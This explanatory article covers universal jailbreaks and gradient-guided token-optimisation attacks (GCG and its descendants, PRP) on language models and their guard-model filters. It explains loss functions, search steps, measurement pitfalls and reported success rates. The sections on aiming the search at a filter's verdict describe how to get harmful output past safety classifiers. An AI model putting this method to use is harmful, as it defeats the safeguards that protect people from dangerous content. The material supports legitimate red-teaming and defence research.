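# Universal jailbreaks and token-optimisation attacks on the input and output filters of language models

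## How filters guard a language model and what counts as a universal jailbreak

A capable language model can explain how to do serious harm, so developers train it to refuse some requests. Many now also add filters, which are separate classifiers that check the user's messages and the model's answers. A jailbreak is a change to a harmful request that gets a harmful answer the developer meant to withhold. A universal jailbreak is one reusable text that does this for most harmful requests in a domain, including ones its maker never tried. Automated search can produce such texts, and the ones that work against filters often look like gibberish.

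### From request to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in that vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program then picks the next token from those probabilities, usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness.

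The model generates refusals by the same process. During training, developers adjust the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output, until a harmful request makes the opening words of a refusal far more probable than the opening words of an answer, though an answer remains possible. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from Meta. With one try per request, none of their three judging methods counted any successes. With 100 tries per request, at an ordinary temperature, half of the requests drew at least one answer that a judging model rated harmful. An informal check by hand gave a figure closer to 42%.

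Filters give the developer further chances to stop such answers. An input filter reads the request, an output filter reads the response, and an exchange filter reads both together. Suppose a user asks for instructions for building a weapon. The input filter scores the request from 0 to 1. If the score reaches a threshold, the system refuses, and the main model, which answers users, need not run. If the score is below the threshold, the main model receives the request and may still refuse it. If it answers, the output filter scores the answer, and the user sees the answer only if that score is also low enough.

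*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) expresses this arrangement as a rule. Let *q* be the request, *m*(*q*) the main model's response, *f* and *g* the scores of the input and output filters, and *t* and *u* their thresholds. The user receives *m*(*q*) if *f*(*q*) < *t* and *g*(*m*(*q*)) < *u*, and an empty text otherwise.

An attack on the whole system thus has to get past three obstacles with one message, and a text that always fools one component can still fail at another. The chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each step, given success at the earlier steps. If a message passes the input filter 80% of the time, then draws a harmful answer from the main model 50% of the time, and that answer passes the output filter 25% of the time, the attack succeeds on 10% of tries.

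Output filters differ in what they read. McKenzie and colleagues did not show theirs the user's request, because a string in the request that fools the input filter might also fool an output filter that reads it. The drawback is that some answers are hard to judge without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), who built filters for the AI company Anthropic, partly addressed this problem by training their input filter to block requests that set up a code that would make the answer meaningless to anyone who had not seen the request.

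Users expect to see an answer as the model writes it, and a filter that checks only the finished answer would delay all of it. Sharma and colleagues' output filter instead predicts after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once that prediction crosses the threshold. This design depends on the surrounding software as much as on the classifier. In one of their tests, a software fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged the answer.

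### How a guard model reaches a verdict

Many filters are themselves language models, usually called guard models. A current example is Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral released in August 2026. It has 3 billion parameters (weights), which is small for a language model, and anyone may download it and run it on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory, according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026).

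Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, reduce every moderation task to one yes-or-no question. The input has three fields: an instruction that sets the context and the strictness, a query such as whether the content promotes violence, and the document, which may be a request, a response or both. Shieldstral does not write out an assessment. The program looks only at the logits for the tokens "yes" and "no" at the next position and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. With *y* for the "yes" logit and *n* for the "no" logit, the score is

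*s* = exp(*y*) / (exp(*y*) + exp(*n*)).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(*y*) gives *s* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*y* − *n*))), so the score depends only on the gap between the two logits. A gap of zero gives 0.5, which is also the default threshold. In Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, a question about exercises for core strength scores 0.003, a gap of about −5.8, and a question about hurting someone without getting caught scores 0.986, a gap of about +4.3. If an attacker can find extra tokens that lower the second gap by a little more than 4.3, the verdict flips, even if a person would still understand the question the same way. A guard model is a convenient target for numerical search because its decision depends on one number, which each added token may raise or lower.

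Shieldstral reaches an average F1 of 84.9% on standard text benchmarks, level with a guard model of 20 billion parameters. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that break the policy) and recall (the share of policy-breaking texts that the model flags). The benchmarks are fixed collections of text, some of them adversarial but none written to target Shieldstral. A high F1 is therefore weak evidence that Shieldstral would flag strings optimised against it.

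### What the threshold trades

The operator can choose the threshold that turns a score into a verdict. In an example from Mistral's guide, a user of an educational platform for children asks for a scary story about monsters that eat people. Shieldstral scores the request 0.531, so a threshold of 0.3 or 0.5 blocks it and a threshold of 0.7 lets it through. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful content but also raises the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the system blocks.

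Training also changes the balance between precision and recall. In a test on fine-grained policy categories, a version of Shieldstral trained only on public datasets had a precision of 90.8% and a recall of 46.0%, so it missed more than half of the violations. After Calvi and colleagues added examples written by another language model, recall rose to 95.0%, but precision fell to 75.9%, so about a quarter of the flags were wrong. The added examples improved the filter's F1 score, but an operator with many harmless users might hesitate to use it.

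Harmless requests make up nearly all the traffic of an ordinary assistant, so even a low rate of mistaken refusals affects many requests. Sharma and colleagues reported that an improved version of their filters raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. McKenzie and colleagues instead set every filter combination they tested to refuse 15% of a collection of harmless requests, so that no guard model could look safer just by blocking more. Per million requests, the first rate means 3,800 additional refusals and the second means 150,000 refusals. The comparison is rough, because the second collection includes harmless questions that language models often refuse by mistake, and everyday traffic would probably trigger fewer blocks. McKenzie and colleagues call their 15% rate impractically high for most uses. It also favours the defender, because the same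 filters would let more attacks through at a more practical threshold.

### Jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks

McKenzie and colleagues decide whether an attack has worked by judging the response against the original request, not the altered one. If a user changes a request for a weapon recipe into a request for the history of that weapon, and gets the history, this does not count as a jailbreak.

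Token optimisation is an automated search that changes a string token by token, keeping the changes that move a numerical loss in the attacker's favour. Persuasion rewords the request as a fluent argument, for example by appealing to an authority or to evidence.

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and yields detailed, specific information. They reason that a non-expert trying to carry out a complicated process has many questions and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a single lucky answer helps little. They applied this definition in a contest with cash prizes, where contestants had to get answers to ten set questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would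 give.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) use a different threshold in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI. They count an attack as universal if it succeeds on 75% of the 72 requests in a domain, which is 54 requests. (Their report gives the threshold as "greater than" 75% in one passage and "at least" 75% in another, a difference of one request.) An attack that had a 75% chance on each question, independently, would get through ten questions in a row only about 6% of the time, so it could be universal on the leaderboard and still win nothing in the contest. However, contestants could revise and retry their attacks, while the leaderboard's makers tested attacks they had fixed in advance.

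The meaning of "universal" also depends on the target. A string that gets most harmful requests past a filter is universal against that filter, but not against the complete system if the main model still refuses them all. McKenzie and colleagues searched for universal strings against the filters and used a different method on the main model.

### What the attacker can see

The difficulty of the search depends on what the attacker can learn from each attempt. With white-box access, the attacker has a component's weights and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the score. With score access, the attacker sees only the score itself. With one-bit access, the attacker learns only whether the filter flagged the text, and so can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

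McKenzie and colleagues distinguish three situations by whether the attacker can tell which component blocked a query. In the most exposed, separable access, the attacker can query each component alone. Some companies do sell their moderation filter as a separate service, although someone who could also run the main model directly would have no need to beat its filters. Under semi-separable access, every query goes through the whole system, but the attacker can work out where it stopped. For example, a filter may return one fixed sentence while the main model words each refusal differently, or a block at the input may arrive sooner than a block at the output. Under inseparable access, all failures look alike, so the attacker cannot know whether to change the part of the message aimed at the input filter or the part aimed at the output filter.

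The two axes are independent, and the developer does not fully control either. A service that puts an unmodified copy of Shieldstral in front of its model may reveal only one bit per query, but an attacker who guesses which filter it uses can download the weights and run the search on their own hardware.

### How studies count success

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, under a stated judge and a stated number of attempts. The unit is normally the request. If a study allows *K* attempts and any one of them works, the request counts as a success. For independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

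1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

An attack with a 10% chance of success on each try has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, because the probability that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 0.35.

The formula applies only if every request has the same 10% chance of success, which is rarely true. If one request in ten always succeeds and the other nine never do, the success rate is 10% after one try and still 10% after ten. How fast the rate rises with repeated tries depends on how the chances vary between requests, which the average for single tries doesn't show.

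Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found published comparisons that ignore the number of tries. One earlier study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the best-known token-optimisation algorithm, but it counted the best of 392 responses per request for its own method and only one response for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2-7B 50 times each, at a high temperature, and reached 83%. In another group's evaluation, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on that model. The judges were not identical, so the five-point gap means little, but any new attack should evidently be expected to beat plain repetition.

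The denominator of the success rate can also differ. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) divides the number of jailbroken conversations by the total number of conversations. If each request had ten conversations, each with an independent 10% chance of success, this method would give a rate of 10%. The usual method, which counts a request as jailbroken if any of its conversations succeeds, would give 65%.

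Attacks also have settings, and an attacker can make more attempts by trying several of them. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested a method in which a second language model revises the request after each response, using three instruction templates and up to three rounds of revision. Against the open model Mistral-7B, the best setting succeeded on 69% of requests and the average setting on about 40%. The three templates together, at three rounds, reached 88% because they succeeded on different requests. Papers tend to report the rate for the best single setting, which understates how often an attacker with time to try several can succeed.

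The scoring method may matter more than any of these factors. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small models with no filters around them and scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A fine-tuned classifier, a smaller model trained on human preferences between answers, gives a risk score. The language model Qwen3 uses a written rubric to score how specific and convincing the answer is. The results below are for GCG and for PAP (Persuasive Adversarial Prompts), the main persuasion method, across 150 combinations of request and model.

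| Judge | GCG | PAP |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 66.0% | 62.0% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3 with rubric | 26.7% | 52.7% |

GCG leads PAP slightly in the first row and by a lot in the second, but PAP has twice GCG's rate in the third. These results don't establish which attack is stronger, because PAP had five rewordings per request while GCG had one final response, and Qwen3 helped to judge the PAP rewordings it had written. Keyword matching is clearly flawed. Translating requests into rarely used languages scored 96.0% by keywords but 2.7% by the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of one model's responses and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

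Two studies that both use the StrongREJECT rubric set different cut-offs for a successful jailbreak. The rubric rates a response's specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5. McKenzie and colleagues count a response as successful only if it is not a refusal and scores 5 on both scales. Nguyen and colleagues require a combined score above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and under the published formula, ratings of 3 and 4 are enough.

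Judges also make errors, which affect the measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues show that if an attack's true success rate is *a*, the expected measured rate is *a* times the share of real successes that the judge recognises, plus (1 − *a*) times the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On the leaderboard, Timm and colleagues count a response as a jailbreak only if it passes three automated checks, for compliance, relevance and harmful content. They compared this judge's verdicts with human labels on 600 responses and found that it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures. If those error rates were the same for every attack, an attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to have a measured rate of 75%. The error rates surely vary between attacks (the judge missed about a third of the successes in biology and 11% in cybersecurity),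 but the leaderboard's counts of universal jailbreaks are more likely too low than too high.

Finally, the requests have to be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 requests labelled harmful. Models answered between 31% and 52% of them without any attack. Some asked for tips on using dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break the cited company policy for one of the ten requests under political activities.

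Two better-built collections recur in research on filters. StrongREJECT, which shares its name with the rubric, holds 313 requests on subjects that include illegal goods, violence, hate and disinformation. ClearHarm contains only requests about weapons, chosen because they have no innocent use and any compliant answer would have to contain dangerous information. Although these requests are blatantly harmful, most of the guard models that McKenzie and colleagues tested let more attacks through on ClearHarm than on StrongREJECT. Two filters that they made by giving ordinary chat models a few worked examples let fewer through on ClearHarm, where they stopped every persuasive rewording.

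## How gradient-guided search finds an adversarial string

A model's refusal and a guard model's verdict both depend on the probabilities of a few tokens, and added text can shift those probabilities. Finding text that shifts them far enough is a search problem, similar to the older problem of fooling an image classifier. An attacker with white-box access to a classifier computes how each pixel affects a loss, a number that falls as the output gets closer to what the attacker wants, and then changes all the pixels slightly to lower it. Tokens can't be adjusted slightly in this way because they are discrete, so an attacker can only replace one token with another.

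### From small steps to single swaps

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in later computation. An attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to those numbers, and a small step against the gradient would lower the loss. However, the new list of numbers almost never matches the embedding of a real token, so no text the attacker could type would produce it. Rounding the new list to the nearest token's embedding usually gives back the original token.

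An attacker can't test every string, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 strings of 20 tokens. Even changing one token at a time leaves 640,000 possible swaps, and the attacker must run the model again to measure the effect of each one.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a cheap way to estimate the effects of all the swaps at once. They represented each token as a one-hot vector, which has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token in use and 0 everywhere else. Swapping token *a* for token *b* changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. If *g*ₐ and *g*_b are the gradient's values for those two entries, the estimated change in the loss is

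Δ*L* ≈ *g*_b − *g*ₐ.

One forward pass (running the model on the text) and one backward pass (computing the gradient) give these values for every token at every position.

Ebrahimi and colleagues used this estimate to change single characters in news stories so that a classifier assigned them to the wrong topic. Their search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories, even when they required it to be 90% confident in its wrong answer. People's median accuracy was less than two percentage points lower on the altered stories than on the originals. Changing whole words was much harder, because a new word may change what the text means. With rules to preserve the meaning, they could fool a sentiment classifier on only 2% of the sentences it had classified correctly.

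An attacker can avoid that difficulty by leaving the text unchanged and adding a string beside it, which can then be reused with many texts. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for strings that minimised the average loss over a whole dataset. Three words placed before positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Accuracy was 46% with one added word and 13% with ten. The same search method, with about thirty racist statements as targets, also found a string that made GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, produce racist text after harmless openings.

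The next step came from research unrelated to attacks. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) developed *AutoPrompt* to test what language models know, because they suspected that handwritten prompts were a poor test. Their program took one position in the prompt, used the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens for it, ran the model on every shortlisted candidate and kept the best. The best prompt looked like a random handful of words. With a prompt found this way, one model labelled the sentiment of film reviews correctly 91.4% of the time, compared with 85.2% with a handwritten prompt.

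### The loss that GCG lowers

Models trained to refuse harmful requests resisted these methods at first, and some researchers reported that they could not build reliable attacks by automated search. Zou, Wang and colleagues succeeded with GCG, a small modification of AutoPrompt, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG leaves the user's request unchanged and adds an adversarial suffix.

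The attacker first chooses a target, which is an opening that the answer should have. If *x* is the request, *s* the suffix and *t*₁, …, *t*_H the tokens of the target, the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the target:

*L*(*s*) = −Σᵢ log *p*(*tᵢ* | *x*, *s*, *t*₁, …, *tᵢ*₋₁).

The loss is the sum of one term for each token in the target. A term is small when the model gives its token a high probability, and zero only when that probability is 1. If the target has five tokens and each has a probability of 0.8, the whole target has a probability of about 0.33 and the loss is about 1.1.

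Zou and colleagues chose targets that agree to the request and restate it, such as "Sure, here is how to" followed by the task. Restating the request keeps the answer on the subject. If the target were only "Sure", a suffix telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke would also make that word more likely, without producing any harmful content. They also considered using a complete harmful answer as the target, but that would require one particular wording when many others might be more likely, and it would tie the suffix to one request.

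If the model is made to begin its answer by agreeing and naming the task, the rest tends to follow, because each token depends on the tokens before it. Refusal training mainly makes the first words of a refusal more probable. After an opening that agrees, the requested content is a more natural continuation than a refusal.

A model can still write the target opening and then refuse, or write something useless, and the loss would be just as low. *ECHO* (2026) points out that most of GCG's successors have the same weakness, since they also reward signs of compliance rather than the harmfulness of the full answer. *ECHO*'s method ranks candidates by the harmfulness of the full answer, so the model has to write one for each candidate.

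### One iteration, step by step

The search starts from a placeholder string, which was 20 tokens long in the original experiments, and repeats five steps:

1. Run the model on the request, the current string and the target, and compute the gradient for every one-hot entry in the string.
2. At each position, shortlist the tokens with the most negative gradient values. Zou and colleagues shortlisted 256.
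3. Make a batch of candidates (512 in the original experiments). Each is a copy of the current string with one token changed: the program picks a position at random, then picks a replacement at random from the shortlist for that position.
4. Run the model on every candidate and measure its true loss.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and start again from there.

With 20 positions and 256 tokens for each, the shortlists contain 5,120 swaps, so each batch covers about a tenth of them. Over 500 iterations, the program measures the loss of 256,000 candidates. In the published version, it moves to the best candidate in the batch even if the current string has a lower loss, so the loss sometimes rises.

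Many implementations also discard candidates whose tokens change when they are converted to text and back. The search works on tokens, but an attacker sends text, which the target system splits into tokens again. If two neighbouring tokens together spell a longer token in the vocabulary, the system may use that token instead, and it then processes a different sequence from the one the search tested.

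Suppose that the current loss is 2.0, and that the batch includes three swaps at the same position. The token now at that position has a gradient value of 0.2, and the three possible replacements have values of −0.7, −0.5 and −0.2. Subtracting 0.2 from each gives predicted changes of −0.9, −0.7 and −0.4. The program then runs the model on all three candidates. (All of these numbers are invented.)

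| Swap | Predicted fall | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Second | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Third | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The second swap is the better one, although the gradient ranked the first higher. It lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.3, which raises the probability of the target opening from about 14% to about 27%. The gradient is useful only for drawing up the shortlist, because a program that relied on it without measuring the loss would have chosen the first swap and gained almost nothing.

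Predictions can be this far off because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. *TAO-Attack* (2026) explains that the predicted fall depends on both the length of the move from the old embedding to the new one and how closely that move follows the downhill direction. A distant token can therefore rank high on the shortlist even if it lies well off the downhill direction, and the prediction is least reliable for long moves.

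Checking the candidates also takes nearly all the computation. According to *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024), building the shortlist takes one forward and one backward pass, while checking a batch of 512 candidates takes 512 forward passes. The paper proposes screening candidates with a smaller model first.

If GCG's success depends mainly on measuring the loss of candidate strings, a less accurate gradient should do little harm. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*. They replaced the backward pass with a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the model's internal state, and kept the rest of GCG unchanged. On HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, the success rate went from 49.4% to 50.9% on one small model, from 17.2% to 19.4% on Llama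 2-7B and from 5.0% to 4.4% on a third. These differences are all within the margin of error. Suffixes of random tokens, chosen without any search, succeeded on only 5.9% of requests to the first model and 8.1% to Llama 2-7B, so the search clearly helps even with approximate gradients.

GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in which token positions it searches in each iteration. AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and tests the whole batch of candidates there, so the iteration makes no progress if that position has no good replacement. GCG spreads the same number of candidates over all positions.

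### One string for many requests

A string found for one request may fail on the next. To make a string universal, Zou and colleagues minimised the sum of the losses over many requests, each with its own target:

*L*(*s*) = *L*₁(*s*) + *L*₂(*s*) + … + *L*ₘ(*s*).

Here *Lⱼ*(*s*) is the loss for request *j* when the string *s* follows it. Suppose one swap lowers the loss on the first of two requests by 0.6 but raises it on the second by 0.5, while another swap lowers both by 0.2. The first swap lowers the sum by 0.1 and the second by 0.4, so the program keeps the second. It therefore tends to reject swaps that exploit a quirk of a single request. The sum can still be low when the string fails on one request, because very low losses on the others can offset that request's high loss.

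The five steps stay the same, with two additions. The program limits the length of each request's gradient before summing them, so that no single request dominates the shortlist. It also begins with one request and adds the next only when the current string works on all the earlier ones, which Zou and colleagues found more effective than starting with the full set. Computation grows with the number of requests, and with 25 of them, a batch of 512 candidates needs 12,800 forward passes.

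The sum can also include several models, as long as they divide text into the same tokens. Zou and colleagues did this to find strings that would work on models whose weights they did not have.

### What GCG achieved in 2023

Zou and colleagues used GCG and AutoPrompt to attack two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2-7B, with the same number of candidates per iteration for each method. In the hardest test, an attack succeeded only if the model output a particular harmful sentence word for word. In the others, any real attempt to comply counted as a success.

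| Test | Vicuna, AutoPrompt | Vicuna, GCG | Llama 2, AutoPrompt | Llama 2, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful sentence | 25% | 88% | 3% | 57% |
| A separate string for each request | 95% | 99% | 45% | 56% |
| One string, on the 25 requests used to find it | 96% | 100% | 36% | 88% |
| The same string, on 100 new requests | 98% | 98% | 35% | 84% |

On Vicuna, which was easy to jailbreak, the two methods differed only in the first test. On Llama 2, the change in how GCG picks positions made a large difference, and a single suffix worked on 84 of 100 requests not used in the search. Surprisingly, this shared suffix did better on Llama 2 than suffixes made for one request at a time. Summing the loss over requests may steer the search away from suffixes that work only by a narrow margin, but the shared result comes from one suffix per model, so it could partly be luck.

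The paper became famous for its results on commercial models. Zou and colleagues optimised strings on Vicuna and related open models, then tried them on 388 new requests. At least one string worked on 86.6% of the requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4, 66.0% to Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% to Anthropic's Claude 2. The paper's running text gives slightly higher figures for the two GPT models. These rates allow up to four strings per request and, for PaLM 2, eight responses per string. The best single short suffix reached 47.4% on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4.

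The scoring was probably generous. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) follows Zou and colleagues in counting successes by keyword matching. In a comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, keyword matching gave GCG more than twice the success rate that a rubric did.

Newer models are also harder to attack this way. In the experiments by Ciosek and colleagues, plain GCG succeeded on 5.0% of HarmBench requests to Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, and on none of the requests in a second collection. They measured 17.2% on Llama 2-7B, far below the 56% in the table, although the requests and scoring differ. The 2023 figures are therefore a poor guide to how often plain GCG works now.

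### What later methods changed

*Claudini* (2026) counts more than 30 descendants of GCG. Most keep its overall structure and change one or two parts.

Many variants of gradient-guided search change the loss. A margin loss pushes the logit of each target token above all the others by a set amount. A clamped loss leaves out target tokens that already have a probability above 60%, so that the search concentrates on tokens the model is still unlikely to produce. Other variants add a term based on the model's internals, such as how much attention (the weight the model gives to earlier tokens) goes to the adversarial string, or how closely the model's internal state lines up with a direction associated with refusing. Some attackers keep the loss and replace the target. A given model may rarely write the stock opening, so they use the first words that the same model writes after someone has disabled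 its refusals.

Some methods change the shortlist to make better use of the gradient. MAC uses momentum, averaging the current gradient with those of earlier iterations so that one misleading gradient has less effect. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the best candidates usually replace a token whose own gradient value is positive, as the formula for Δ*L* would suggest, so its method draws positions only from those tokens. A search that always takes the best available option can also get stuck at a string that no single swap improves. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) proposes choosing with some randomness, so that the search sometimes accepts a worse option that may lead to a better string.

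The starting point also matters because a search that changes one token at a time often ends near where it began. Some attackers begin with a string that worked on another request or with a handwritten jailbreak. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) instead runs several short searches and continues from the most promising results.

The string also does not have to be at the end of the request. In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried a five-token string at every possible position in 50 harmful requests, with 100 iterations of GCG per position. The end of the request never gave the lowest loss. The searches were short, but the result suggests that the usual suffix is more a habit than a well-founded choice. When the team spread 20 tokens over the positions that received the most attention from the model, the success rate was on average 14% higher than with suffixes.

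Two other families of methods don't use gradient-guided token swaps. One, continuous relaxation, lets each position hold a blend of tokens or any point in embedding space, so that ordinary small gradient steps work again, and converts the result to real tokens during or after the search. The conversion is the weak point because a blend with a very low loss may have no real token nearby that does as well. Zou and colleagues tested two such methods, and neither got the model to produce any of the target harmful sentences exactly.

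Gradient-free methods only measure losses, so they need numerical scores from the model but not its weights. They may change tokens at random, combine parts of the best strings found so far, or take candidate tokens from a language model's predictions, which also makes the string read more like ordinary text. *SALSA* (2026) describes newer attacks that train a model to generate adversarial suffixes directly, without a fresh search for each request. This takes more computation at the start but much less per attack.

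### Which changes help

Most of these improvements come from papers that used different models, budgets and requests, and that often changed several things at once. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) built *TROPT*, an open-source toolkit that runs the methods under identical conditions. They gave 14 optimisers the same loss and the same compute limit, roughly that of one original GCG run. Each optimiser attacked four open models, using 15 requests from ClearHarm and three random starts per request. For each of the 180 cases, they ranked the optimisers by the lowest loss each had reached, and then averaged the ranks. By their statistical test, two optimisers differ reliably only if their average ranks are at least 1.48 apart.

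GCG did well for a method from 2023, with an average rank of about 4.5. MAC, which adds momentum to GCG, averaged about 3.5, too close to GCG to be a reliable improvement. Only PAL clearly beat GCG, with an average of about 3. It makes small changes to how GCG samples candidates and tests 128 per iteration instead of 512, which leaves computation for more iterations. HotFlip, which makes the best swap according to the gradient without measuring any losses, came last by a clear margin. The two continuous relaxation methods also did poorly.

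A version of PAL that used random numbers in place of the gradient to shortlist candidates, then measured them carefully, averaged about 5, about the same as GCG with the same amount of computation. The gradient still helps, since PAL itself did clearly better than its random version. But keeping a model's weights secret protects it less than one might expect if an attacker can still obtain numerical scores.

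The rankings by loss agreed closely with those by how harmful the answers were (a correlation of 0.90), but a lower loss on one request doesn't make a string universal. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore ran a second experiment, testing eight changes to the rest of the attack, one at a time. They kept MAC as the optimiser and attacked Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. For each version of the attack, they optimised 45 strings, each on a single request. They then added every string to 100 new requests and averaged the StrongREJECT scores of the answers.

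| Change to the baseline attack | Median score on new requests |
|---|---|
| Margin loss | Slightly below baseline |
| Clamped loss | Below baseline |
| Extra term for attention to the string | Slightly below baseline |
| Extra term for the refusal direction | Slightly above baseline |
| Target words from a copy of the model that doesn't refuse | More than 1.5 times baseline |
| Imitating that copy's token probabilities | More than 1.5 times baseline |
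| Handwritten starting string | More than 2 times baseline |
| Handwritten jailbreak template around the request | Highest, with every string above 60% |

The four much-studied changes to the loss made little difference. Changing the target helped much more, which suggests the stock opening had been limiting the attack. The handwritten starting string raised the median further but made results much less consistent. Ben-Tov and Sharif did not test that string without optimisation, so it is unclear how much the search added. These results come from one model and 15 requests.

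They also repeated the experiment with the summed loss, optimising each string on ten requests at once. Most versions without the template became more universal, as Zou and colleagues' results would suggest. Attacks with targets from the non-refusing copy reached about 2.9 times the baseline's median. The clamped loss and the attention term, which had seemed useless with one request, reached about 1.5 times the baseline, so a change that fails with one request may still help with ten. Combining changes brought no large gains. The attention term improved two of the stronger attacks with one request but weakened them with ten.

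The handwritten template had the highest scores, but a control test showed that the search contributed little to them. A meaningless row of punctuation marks scored 2% when Ben-Tov and Sharif added it to the requests alone, and 72% when they put it inside the template. Replacing the punctuation with optimised strings raised the average by at most about six points, and two of the versions optimised on ten requests scored lower than the template with punctuation. Reporting only the combined score would have greatly overstated what token optimisation contributed.

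## How the search is aimed at the filter itself

A string that makes a main model answer does little to get the answer past a filter. In *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025), GCG strings drew harmful answers on 64.7% of requests across 13 models, with eight attempts per request. When Llama Guard 3, an open guard model from Meta, also checked the answers, the rate fell to 8.5%. *PRP* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar drop on the open model Vicuna-33B, from 90% without a filter to 16% with Llama 2-70B as an output filter. The searches that produced these strings did not measure a filter's verdict, so they did not select for strings that change it. An attacker who wants to fool the filter has to include its verdict in the loss that the search minimises.

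### A loss built on the verdict

GCG's usual loss falls as the opening of a compliant answer becomes more probable. To attack a guard model, the attacker replaces that opening with the token that means "not harmful", which depends on the question the guard is asked. Shieldstral answers "yes" when a text breaks the policy, while Llama Guard answers "safe" or "unsafe". Mangaokar and colleagues asked most of their guard models whether a text contained harmful content, so the token was "No".

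Let *p*(*s*, *r*) be the probability that the guard model answers "No" when the string *s* stands before the text *r*. For a training set of harmful texts *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ, the search looks for the string that maximises the average

*J*(*s*) = (*p*(*s*, *r*₁) + … + *p*(*s*, *r*ₙ)) / *n*.

The loss is the same quantity with its sign reversed. PRP's formula takes the average over every possible text, which nobody can compute, so Mangaokar and colleagues used 20 harmful responses of 100 tokens each, written by a model without refusal training. The rest of the search closely follows GCG, with a 20-token prefix instead of a suffix. With 256 candidates and 20 responses, one iteration takes 5,120 forward passes, and the search may run for 500 iterations.

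In some ways a guard model is an easier target than a main model, which may still refuse after writing the target opening. A guard model of this kind gives a verdict and stops, and the text passes once "No" is more probable than "Yes". The training texts are also fixed, so the program doesn't have to wait for a main model to write anything. With an output filter, the difficulty is then getting the main model to include the string in its own answer, which PRP deals with in a second stage.

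### Averages and pass marks

The average can favour the wrong string. Suppose a text passes if the guard model gives "not harmful" a probability above 0.5, and the search compares two strings on three harmful texts. (These numbers are invented.)

| String | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Mean | Texts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 2 of 3 |
| Y | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 3 of 3 |

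X has the higher mean, but only Y gets all three texts past the filter. X's extra margin on the first two texts raises its mean but doesn't change whether they pass.

PRP's program stops successfully only when every training text passes, so it would never return X as a finished result. However, it applies this test only to the candidate it has chosen by the average. If X and Y were in the same batch, it would keep X and discard Y, even though Y meets the condition for success. It would then carry on searching because one text still failed with X.

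Logarithms reduce the problem. If the attacker uses the sum of −log *p*, as GCG does for its target tokens, X has a loss of 2.46 and Y a loss of 1.53, so the search keeps Y. The logarithm penalises X heavily for the probability of 0.10. But a string with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.45 would have a loss of only 0.82 and still fail on the third text, because neither loss takes the pass mark into account.

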